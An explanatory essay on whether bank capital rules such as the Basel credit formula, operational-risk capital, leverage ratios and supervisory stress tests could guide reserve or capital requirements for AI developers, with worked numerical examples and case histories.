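Mehta's tier boundaries are not based on a record of losses, unlike many of the risk weights that large banks calculate for themselves. Those weights come from a formula that starts with counts of borrowers who stopped paying. The formula shows what a regulator would have to know about an AI model to set a capital requirement in the same way.

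### Expected and unexpected loss

Suppose a bank lends 100 million in equal amounts to 1,000 companies. In an average year 1% of such companies default, and the bank fails to recover 45% of what they owe. Its expected loss is:

1% × 45% × 100 million = 450,000 a year

Banks treat this as a cost of lending. They cover it with the interest they charge and with provisions, which are deductions from profit for loans likely to go bad. Capital is for unexpected loss, the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average. The bank could lose the whole 100 million in one year. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) rejects holding capital against a loss that large, because it is very unlikely and the money would do more good elsewhere. Supervisors decide how often they are prepared to see a bank run out of capital, then calculate how much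 capital it needs to meet that limit.

Bank capital formulas use value at risk, set for loans at 99.9% over one year, so losses should exceed it about once in a thousand years. Required capital is value at risk minus expected loss. Banks have a few decades of lending records at best, so the formula estimates such rare losses by assuming a shape for the loss distribution. The Basel Committee chose such a high percentage partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the formula itself.

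Value at risk marks where the worst cases begin, but it does not measure how bad they are. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise causes none, its 99.9% value at risk is zero, because 99.99% of years pass without a loss. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 0.1% of years. One in ten of those years contains the catastrophe, so the expected shortfall is $10 billion. Expected shortfall is a much better measure for rare disasters, and the Basel rules now use it for traded assets. It also requires more knowledge, because it depends on the probability of the catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected shortfall falls to $1 billion, while the value at risk stays at zero.

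### The credit formula

For a one-year loan to a company, the capital requirement is:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

- K is the capital required, as a share of the amount lent.
- PD, the probability of default, is the share of similar borrowers who default in an average year.
- LGD, loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank does not get back.
- ρ (rho), the asset correlation, measures how far borrowers' fortunes depend on the general economy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
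- Φ converts a point on the standard bell curve into the probability of a result below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09.

The economist Robert Merton supplied the underlying idea, which is that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. Each company's assets change partly with the economy (Z) and partly through its own luck (ε), and both follow the bell curve:

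change in assets = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The company defaults if the result falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), the threshold that makes its overall probability of default equal to PD. The formula then sets Z at −3.09, an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, and calculates the company's probability of default in that economy. Across thousands of small loans, borrowers' individual good and bad luck largely cancels out, so this probability is very nearly the share of borrowers who default. Subtracting PD removes the expected loss, which the bank has already covered.

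With PD at 1%, LGD at 45% and ρ at 0.20, the part inside the outer Φ is:

(−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090) / 0.894 = −1.056

Φ(−1.056) is about 14.6%. In the very bad year, then, 14.6% of borrowers default instead of 1%, and K is 45% × (14.6% − 1%), or about 6.1% of the amount lent. Lower values of PD give much less capital:

| Probability of default | Share defaulting in the very bad year | Capital, as a share of the loan |
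|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 0.2% |

If the probability of default (PD) is uncertain by a factor of 100, the capital requirement is uncertain by a factor of about 30. A bank with 40 in company loans would need 2.4 in capital under the top row of the table and 0.08 under the bottom row.

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (internal ratings-based) sets a minimum probability of default (PD) of 0.05% for company loans, which gives capital of about 0.7%. It also fixes loss given default (LGD) for banks that are not allowed to estimate their own, at 45% for unsecured senior loans to financial firms and 40% for those to other companies. Supervisors used their records of defaults to set the correlation between 12% and 24% for large companies, and the *IRB approach* multiplies it by 1.25 for loans to large financial firms. So even when a bank supplies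 its own numbers, regulators limit them, and those limits also draw on experience.

### The same inputs for an AI deployment

The probability of default (PD) would have to become the annual probability that a deployment causes a defined harm. Bank rules count a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment, or earlier if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. A regulator could define that harm about as clearly, for instance as damage above $1 billion. But the probability would change whenever the developer updated the model or connected it to new tools, and it could change overnight if someone found a new jailbreak.

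LGD is harder to apply to AI because it is a share of the amount at stake. A bank can lose at most what it lends. A developer might earn $1 million from a customer whose use of the AI model causes $1 billion of damage, and neither the contract nor the accounts show the maximum possible damage. Without an amount to multiply by, the formula can't convert LGD into a dollar loss.

The correlation would describe how far deployments fail together. It could be very high, since copies of an AI model share its flaws. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) separates ordinary claims from those caused by a flaw in the shared model. If an insurer has N customers who each cost m a year in ordinary claims, it expects to pay N × m a year for these. Shared flaws add q × N × L, where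 q is the annual probability of such an event and L is the average loss per customer when it happens. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers with ordinary claims of $500 each, and a shared flaw has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cost $20,000 per customer. The insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for ordinary claims and $2 million for shared flaws, but in a year when a flaw appears, it owes over $200 million. Adding customers makes ordinary claims per customer more predictable, but it also increases the total loss from a shared flaw.

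At PD 1%, raising ρ from 0.20 to 0.50 triples the required capital, from 6.1% to 18.5%. At PD 0.01%, the same increase in ρ raises capital from 0.2% to 0.7%, but capital then falls to 0.3% at ρ = 0.90 and to zero as ρ approaches 1. This happens because the formula measures the one-in-a-thousand-year loss, and a failure of all deployments together once in 10,000 years is rarer than that. A rule based on 99.9% value at risk would therefore require no capital against the kind of event that worries people most about frontier AI.

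### How much data a rare event needs

The Basel Committee (2022) does not accept estimates that rest purely on judgement. For company loans, banks need at least five years of data to estimate the probability of default and seven to estimate the loss given default, from borrowers and lending standards comparable to today's. Over five years, a bank with 10,000 borrowers collects 50,000 borrower-years of data, and at an annual default rate of 1% it sees about 500 defaults. Many of these defaults will share a cause, such as a recession, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent defaults would, but still a great deal.

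For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evidence consists of years without one. If the annual probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, an observer needs enough quiet years that such a run would have a chance of no more than 5% if p were 1 in 1,000:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

Each of the 3,000 observations is one comparable deployment watched for one year. Five developers running four comparable AI models each would need about 150 years to collect them. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as long. A single catastrophe would raise the number of observations required from 3,000 to about 4,700. Counting users instead of deployments would add observations, but they would not be independent if one flaw could reach all the users at once.

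The years of data would also have to be comparable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, task length would grow about 33,000-fold over the five years of data that Basel requires, so the oldest data would describe systems very different from current ones.

Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem with climate change, where past defaults are a poor guide to future ones. The Basel Committee tells banks to add a "margin of conservatism" that grows with the likely error, and allows some cautious use of expert judgement. That is sensible when a bank has a usable estimate to adjust. But if PD is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, a margin large enough to cover that uncertainty would make up nearly the whole requirement. Developers can also learn from tests and near misses, which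 are far more common than catastrophes, but the estimate then depends on how near misses relate to catastrophes, and there is no record of that either.

### When the largest losses dominate

Knowing how often incidents happen would leave the question of how large they get. Analysts often describe very uneven losses, such as those from earthquakes, with a Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss exceeds x is:

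P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and α, the tail index, controls how quickly large losses become rare. With α at 2, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer. With α at 1, it is only ten times rarer. The 99.9% quantile, the loss that one incident in a thousand exceeds, is m × 1,000^(1/α). If m is $10 million, the results are:

| Tail index α | Average loss | Loss that 1 incident in 1,000 exceeds | Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 |
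|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $20 million | $316 million | $632 million |
| 1.5 | $30 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.2 | $60 million | $3.2 billion | $19 billion |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $10 billion | Infinite |

The average becomes infinite at α = 1 because each tenfold increase in loss size adds the same amount to it. Losses of $100 million to $1 billion are ten times rarer than those of $10 million to $100 million and ten times larger, so the two ranges contribute equally, as does each larger range. Real losses have a ceiling because there is a finite amount to destroy, but below α = 1 the average depends heavily on where the analyst puts that ceiling.

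Small errors in α are hard to avoid. The standard error of the usual estimate is α divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 50 recorded losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range for α runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. The 99.9% quantile could then be anywhere from $0.9 billion to $29 billion, and we could not tell from the records whether the average loss was finite. These calculations assume that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, that they are independent, and that the distribution does not change while the data are collected.

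Heavy tails also undermine the usual remedy of pooling many risks. If α is 2, the extreme losses on ten independent policies are roughly three times those on one, so the insurer gains by combining them. If α is 0.8, they are about eighteen times as large, while the insurer collects only ten times the premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI losses could become this heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the worst cases. It predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. Frontier AI has trouble meeting two of the criteria for insurable risks listed in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which are that insurers can assess the probability and severity of a loss and that the largest possible loss is limited.

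### What capital would do if the numbers were known

Some objections to using capital requirements for AI would remain even with better data. Bank capital works by keeping the bank solvent, which protects its creditors and also the wider economy, since a bank's failure can damage both. The Congressional Research Service points out that a bank left to itself would ignore the damage to the wider economy. But an AI developer can harm outsiders while remaining solvent. If an attacker used its AI model to shut down hospitals, an extra $10 billion of capital on the developer's balance sheet would not have kept them open.

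Limited liability is a further problem, because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) sets out law and economics scholar Steven Shavell's argument that a party which cannot pay for all the harm it causes will disregard the part it cannot pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $50 million a year would cost far less than the harm it prevented, but the developer would spend $30 million a year more than it saved.

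This is also the strongest case for a reserve. If the developer had to put another $60 billion of its owners' money at stake, its expected loss would rise to $80 million and the precaution would pay for itself. The regulator would not need to set the amount precisely, because anything above an extra $30 billion would lead to the same decision. But the money has to be additional, because relabelling $20 billion the developer already owns as a reserve would not change its incentives.

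Trout doubts that the incentive would matter much. Using company finances from mid-2025, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money from investors, but many start-ups could not pay. He concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous.

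That is an intuition rather than a finding, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a reserve to slow a developer down. Trout's conclusion about ability to pay depends on his $20 billion figure, which measures insurers' capacity rather than the size of a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone above $10 trillion. Neither Alphabet nor a small start-up could pay for losses on that scale.

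Some losses cannot be undone at any price. Compensation helps the families of people who die, but if humans lost control of an AI system, there might be nobody able to pay or collect it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes reducing liability for responsible developers, accepts that liability law acts after the event and cannot prevent every harm, so other rules are also needed. Trout suggests that for uninsurable disasters, the government could still charge developers premiums based on their risk, as a tax, and spend the proceeds on safety. The tax might make extinction less likely, though it could not compensate anyone for it.

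A reserve can also pay for a response while an incident is still going on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that deaths and destroyed property accounted for about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the losses came from fear and its effect on spending, and insurers added to them by withdrawing cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped building projects. After an AI incident, money that arrived quickly could limit these indirect losses by paying for emergency repairs and keeping essential services running. The fund could be sized by the cost of the response, which engineers and emergency planners can estimate without knowing how often it will be needed. US nuclear power has a layered arrangement of this kind, with about $500 million from insurers, then about $13 billion from the industry as a whole, then the government. A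 regulator that set similar layers based on what insurers and developers can pay would know how much money was available, but not whether it was enough.

### Rules that need less

Unlike the formula, the leverage ratio doesn't need a probability of default, loss given default or correlation, so errors in the risk weights don't affect it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some economists consider simple rules more resilient under uncertainty, and cites a 2012 speech on the subject by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England. Outsiders can also check the leverage ratio more easily than a risk-weighted one, which helps restore confidence in a crisis.

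A capital rule that does not adjust for risk can encourage banks to take more of it. When the leverage ratio requires more capital than the risk-weighted rules do, a bank has less reason to hold safe assets such as Treasury bonds. In 2024 a strict version of the ratio was the tightest constraint on five of the eight largest US bank groups. Regulators lowered that requirement in 2025, arguing that it should be a backstop to the risk-based requirements.

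The level of a leverage ratio still depends on history, because nothing in the ratio's logic makes 4% right and 3% wrong. The Congressional Research Service points out that no bank would fail if it funded all its assets with capital, but banks might then lend too little. Choosing a lower level means weighing bank failures against lost lending. The 489 US bank failures from 2008 to 2013 showed that the rules had been too weak. Studies of the best level still disagree because they start from different assumptions. For small banks that opt for a simple leverage ratio, Congress let regulators set the requirement anywhere from 8% to 10%. They chose 9% in 2019 and cut it to 8% in 2026. What the rules measure has changed too, since American capital requirements once depended on the population of the bank's city.

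If applied directly to an AI developer, the leverage ratio would measure only whether the company could pay its debts. AI regulators could still usefully copy the practice of pairing a crude limit with a refined one, so that a single mistake does not make both fail. For example, a regulator that used a score like Mehta's could also require outside testing for every AI model above a compute threshold, whatever its score.

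Fixed limits can go further and put a ceiling on losses, which the loss distribution lacks. Basel rules limit a bank's lending to any one borrower to a quarter of the bank's Tier 1 capital, so that no single default can make the bank fail. The size of the limit follows mostly from that purpose, and the bank can apply it without knowing a default rate. Similarly, an AI agent that may spend at most $10,000 a day for each of 1,000 customers can misspend no more than $10 million before someone reviews its spending the next morning. But a spending limit doesn't help with an AI model that explains how to make a pathogen, because one answer to one user may be enough to cause the harm.

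Decision theory has rules for *deep uncertainty*, the situation in which people cannot agree on probabilities at all. Suppose a developer can release an AI model widely, release it in stages to vetted users, or withhold it. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are:

| Decision | If the AI model is safe | If it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release widely | +10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
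| Release in stages | +6 | −8 | 8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Maximin* and *minimax regret* are decision rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, which here is withholding the AI model. Applied consistently, it would forbid almost anything new. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best result available in the same circumstances is smallest. Withholding a safe model falls short by 10, while releasing a dangerous one in stages falls short by 8, so this rule selects the staged release.

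A third method is to calculate how probable danger would have to be to change the decision. With these payoffs, wide release has the highest expected value only if the probability is below about 0.4%, and withholding only if it is above about 43%. Staged release is best in between. Hundredfold uncertainty about the probability changed the bank's capital requirement thirtyfold, but here it leaves the decision unchanged. The developer would need strong evidence only to release widely. A clean record alone would not easily provide it, because showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.4% takes about 750 comparable releases without a disaster.

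The payoffs are still estimates. The most important is the −8, which assumes that the developer can stop a staged release before much harm occurs. If the damage were 12 instead, minimax regret would favour withholding. A developer can partly test this assumption by measuring how long it took to notice misuse and cut off access in earlier releases. But if thieves copied the AI model during the staged release, the developer could not cut off their access, and the loss could be as large as after a wide release.

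## What the record of bank risk models and stress tests shows

Banks have already tried to calculate capital for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures, but regulators abandoned the method after about a decade. These losses resemble those from an AI deployment because no loan amount caps them, and one event can cost more than many years of ordinary errors. In 2014, for example, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle US government claims arising mainly from the sale of mortgage securities.

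### Operational risk capital

Under Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use the *Advanced Measurement Approach*, which required it to estimate its 99.9% value at risk for operational losses over one year. Most banks sorted their past losses into categories, such as external fraud in retail banking, and fitted two curves to each, one for how many losses occur in a year (frequency) and one for how large they are (severity). A computer then simulated many thousands of years, drawing the number of losses from the first curve and the size of each from the second. The bank added up the categories and found the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeded. Few banks had many large losses of their own, so the rules also required them to use other banks' losses, scenarios written by experts and assessments of their own controls.

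Suppose a bank has 25 losses a year above €1 million, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2. With a tail that heavy, one enormous loss usually accounts for most of the damage in the very worst years. The 99.9% annual loss is therefore roughly the size that one loss in 25,000 exceeds:

€1 million × 25,000^(1/1.2) ≈ €4.6 billion

Ten years of records would contain only 250 losses, so the bank would have to extrapolate to an event about a hundred times rarer than the worst one it has seen. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range for the tail index of about 1.05 to 1.35, so the capital requirement could be anywhere from €1.8 billion to €15 billion. A single new loss of €5 billion would raise the estimate from €4.6 billion to €6.3 billion, even if the bank's controls had not changed.

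The choice of curve made the problem worse. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, fitted several severity curves to loss data from large US institutions and found that different curves could give very different capital figures for the same institution. Two similar banks could therefore report quite different requirements, and supervisors could not check which was right because the estimates were for losses expected once in a thousand years. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed scrapping the approach, citing its complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare.

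The Committee's 2017 reforms replaced it with one formula for all banks:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (15 × L / B)^0.8)

L is the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. B depends on the size of the bank's business, measured mainly from its income and expenses. It equals 12% of the first €1 billion of that measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above. A bank with a measure of €10 billion has a B of €1.47 billion. If it loses €98 million in an average year, 15 × L equals B and its capital requirement is B. If its average losses double, the requirement rises by only 24%, to €1.82 billion. With no losses, it would still need about €0.8 billion. National regulators may ignore the loss history and require B, as the European Union does.

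Regulators who had years of loss records from many banks thus settled for a rule that depends mostly on size. The rule is crude, and it shares a flaw with the proposed AI reserve based on token revenue, because a bank that raises its fees looks riskier. But unlike the old approach, it is stable and easy to check. The Committee could also use banks' actual losses to choose its percentages, while an AI regulator that copied the formula would have no comparable evidence.

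### Banks' incentives to underestimate risk

Banks had much better data on loans, but they also had an incentive to underestimate the risk. A lower estimated probability of default reduces the capital a bank must hold, so it can pay more to its shareholders or lend more with the same capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks underestimated risk when doing so lowered their capital requirements. After Basel II took effect in 2007, the banks moved their loans to their own risk models in stages. A bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates while the rules fixed the requirements for others. Where the estimates determined capital, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than estimated. The banks did not underestimate defaults in the same way on the other loans.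 They also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew the real risk.

An error of that size leaves a bank with too little capital. Under the credit formula, with the same inputs as before, a bank that reports a 1% probability of default when the true figure is 2% holds capital equal to 6.1% of the loan instead of 9.3%. However, the study covers one country during a financial crisis, when defaults would have exceeded most forecasts, and the banks chose which loans to move first. Comparing loans within the same bank only partly addresses these problems.

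Trading losses allow quicker checks, because banks estimate a 99% value at risk for each day. Losses should exceed that figure two or three times in 250 trading days. Regulators count these exceptions and use them to set a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement, which starts at 3, rises in steps from the fifth exception and reaches 4 at the tenth. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined exceptions at large banks in North America and Europe. When a bank's equity fell, it had more exceptions in the following quarter. This is consistent with banks underreporting risk when they are short of capital, but a sudden market shock could produce the same pattern by reducing capital and making honest estimates too low. The study therefore also used the steps in the penalty scale, which change how much a bank gains from underreporting, and the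 results supported the underreporting explanation.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a way to detect bias without waiting for losses. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same company on the same terms, so their estimates of its probability of default should be similar. In US supervisory data, banks with less capital systematically gave lower estimates than their partners on the same loans. The banks' estimates therefore differ in a self-serving direction, but the comparison can't show whose estimate is correct, since all the banks in a syndicate could be too optimistic.

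AI regulators could copy the syndicate comparison. It needs only several assessors and one borrower, while the German study needed thousands of loans and a record of defaults. If a developer, a firm it hired and a government institute all scored the same AI model's autonomy or resistance to jailbreaks, a regulator could check whether the developer's scores were consistently more favourable. Banks underreported risk most when capital was scarce, which suggests that regulators should be most suspicious of AI models that score just below a threshold.

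### The output floor

The Basel Committee's 72.5% floor on risk-weighted assets is partly a response to this record. It limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, even if supervisors do not find the error in the bank's risk model. Like the leverage ratio, the floor also gives banks with very safe loans a reason to look for riskier ones.

Adoption has been slow and uneven. The Committee agreed on the floor in 2017, but even this simple safeguard against a well-documented problem will take more than a decade to apply in full. In the European Union, the floor took effect in 2025 at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% only in 2030. The United Kingdom is due to introduce its version in January 2027. Canada moved faster, but in 2025 its regulator stopped at 67.5% and promised at least two years' notice before any increase. US law instead requires the largest banks to calculate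 their capital ratios with both the standard weights and their own risk models, then meet the requirements with whichever result is worse.

An AI regulator could likewise set minimum controls that no developer's own tests could reduce, though somebody would still have to choose the minimum.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Stress tests take the choice of scenario away from the institution, which leaves it less room for optimism. The first US attempt to base capital requirements on such a test still failed badly. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies with a public mission that together owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home mortgages by mid-2008. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost a decade to develop the test. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded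 that companies meeting the standard had almost no risk of insolvency.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, used OFHEO's published equations to rebuild the part of its model that forecast defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They ran it on a large commercial data set of individual loans, using actual house prices and interest rates to separate errors in the risk model from errors in the scenario. Even with these inputs, the model forecast that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, while the actual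 rate by the end of 2007 was about 2%.

OFHEO estimated the risk model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In that data, a borrower who put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen to 16. When the researchers re-estimated the risk model every quarter, using only data available at the time, forecast errors during the housing bust fell by about half. They also tried a version with additional information, including credit scores and local unemployment. The table shows the losses each version projected for these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario, compared with the legal minimum capital of 0.45% for guarantees.

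| Risk model | When projected losses exceeded 0.45% | Projected losses in September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The scenario was also too mild. It copied house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which gave a fall of 11% from the peak, while the actual national fall was almost 18%. OFHEO's scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first ten quarters, the period when new mortgages become most likely to default. With the real price path and the best version of the risk model, the test would have shown a capital shortage in the second half of 2006, nearly two years before the rescue. Frame and colleagues do not think the mild scenario alone proves the test was badly designed, because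 a scenario so severe that neither company could ever fail might have cost more in lost lending than it saved.

Even the improved test gave no warning in 2005. It counted only mortgages the companies already held, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results meant that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. Including future business would have required guessing how many loans the companies would make and how risky those loans would be. In 2002 Congress's audit office advised against including it for that reason.

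Developers face the same problem when they test an AI model before release and then add tools or memory, or release a new version. The test may be accurate for the system as tested, but much of the danger could come from what the developer adds later. A regulator could require a new test after each important change, or require testing the model with more tools than it will have at launch. Neither approach would require an estimate of how often the additions will cause harm.

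It is harder to establish why OFHEO left its test unchanged for so long. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce, and OFHEO published even the individual parameters as part of its rule, which made any important change slow and cumbersome. Frame and colleagues think this turned the test into a compliance exercise and let the companies take risks the test did not capture. They also describe a weak agency facing two very powerful companies, which spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007. Congress controlled OFHEO's annual budget and once made the money conditional on replacing the agency's director. Both explanations fit the history, and it is impossible to tell from a single case how much each contributed.

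### Crisis tests in the United States and Europe

Stress tests regained credibility in 2009, when the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest US bank groups during the financial crisis. It found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion more in capital. Many officials credit the tests with calming investors.

Researchers have used event studies to test whether stress test results give investors new information. These studies compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014) found that investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much they would need. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected lost value when the results appeared. The sample is only 19 banks in a period full of other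 news, and although a price reaction shows that investors learned something, it doesn't show that the Federal Reserve's estimates were right.

In the US test, the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that needed it and could not raise it from investors, which Frame and colleagues consider critical to the test's credibility. A supervisor can announce bad results more freely when it has a remedy ready. An AI evaluator that finds a dangerous capability would similarly need an agreed response, such as restricting access while the developer strengthens its safeguards.

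Europe's first tests went much worse. In July 2010 a committee of European supervisors tested 91 banks and found that seven were short of capital, by €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the next test, in July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia had a capital ratio of 10.4% after stress, about twice the pass mark. Governments began breaking it up in October. The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds only if banks held the bonds for trading, although most were in other accounts, and neither test fully assessed whether a bank could keep borrowing.

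The European Central Bank ran a more convincing test in 2014. Before running any scenario, it checked how banks valued their existing assets and cut those valuations by a total of €48 billion. It then found capital shortfalls totalling €25 billion at 25 of the 130 banks.

A case study of stress testing written to inform AI regulation attributes this improvement, and the contrast between OFHEO and the Federal Reserve, largely to the independence of central banks. The pattern suggests this, but the European Central Bank also had a thorough review of asset values, which the earlier tests lacked. An independent supervisor working from the old figures might have made the same mistakes. This would favour giving an AI evaluator direct access to the model and the developer's records, as well as independence from politicians.

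The Federal Reserve reports that banks in its stress test have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009, adding over $1 trillion in common equity. Regulators also raised minimum capital requirements and added buffers in those years, so the increase cannot be attributed to the stress tests alone. No US recession since the 2008 crisis has resembled it closely enough to check the tests' forecasts.

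### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two bank failures in 2023 had causes outside the stress tests' main scenario. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-dated bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

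The AI case study argues that a stress test should have caught the bank's failure to protect itself against rising rates. But the Federal Reserve was not due to test the bank until 2024, partly because requirements tightened only gradually as a bank grew. Earlier tests would probably have missed the problem unless they used a different scenario, because the main one in 2022 was a severe recession with interest rates near zero, in which the bank's bonds would have gained value.

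Credit Suisse looked sound by the usual measure at the end of 2022, with a CET1 ratio of 14.1%, but after years of scandals and losses, its clients had withdrawn more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the final quarter. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. The case study counts this as a partial success for the post-crisis rules because the sale avoided a public bailout and contagion. Shareholders and some bondholders took heavy losses, but the government also offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank lending. UBS gave up both guarantees that August without making a claim, so taxpayers did not pay for any losses, although the rescue depended on their taking the risk.

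In both cases customers could leave faster than managers could raise money. Even a precise capital ratio does not measure that danger well. An AI model can likewise pass a careful test of whether it helps with biological weapons and still cause a disaster because somebody steals it. A regulator would do better to use several rough tests of different dangers than to keep refining one.

### The Federal Reserve opens its tests

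Until recently the Federal Reserve published its stress test scenarios but not important details of its risk models. Bank groups had objected for years, because the test results help set banks' capital requirements. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on the models and scenarios. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the scenarios should go through the same public process as other rules. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that it had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

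In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed that each year it would publish full documentation of its risk models and ask for comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It argued that a bank that understands its future capital requirement can plan better and may lend more. Outsiders can also find mistakes that the supervisor has missed. Publication is also fairer, because a bank should be able to challenge a calculation that restricts its dividends.

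Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously held Bowman's post, has led the opposition. He predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027, when it could use risk models that reflected the comments. Barr dissented, saying in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the stagnation had already begun because the buffers were out of date.

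The annual test went ahead in June, but without any effect on capital requirements. The Federal Reserve left its risk models largely unchanged because they were still out for comment. The scenario did change:

| Severe scenario | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment rate | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
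| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year interest rate after its fall | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's stress test stayed above their minimum requirements, despite projected losses of about $708 billion, including some $200 billion on credit cards. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Campbell (2026) noted in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. In *Stress testing the stress tests*, Vigna (2026) asked whether such tests were stressful enough.

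The banks' loans had not become safer. Projected loan losses rose, partly because banks had lent more and partly because some assumptions were harsher. Higher projected interest income more than offset the increase. The Federal Reserve's risk models assume that banks with strong recent income will also earn more in a recession, and interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous one. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* therefore attributed the good result to the scenario rather than to better credit quality. We can learn little from the decline in the headline number about whether banks became safer unless we also know what changed in the test. Because rates still fell sharply in the scenario, it did not test the effect of a rate rise like the one that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

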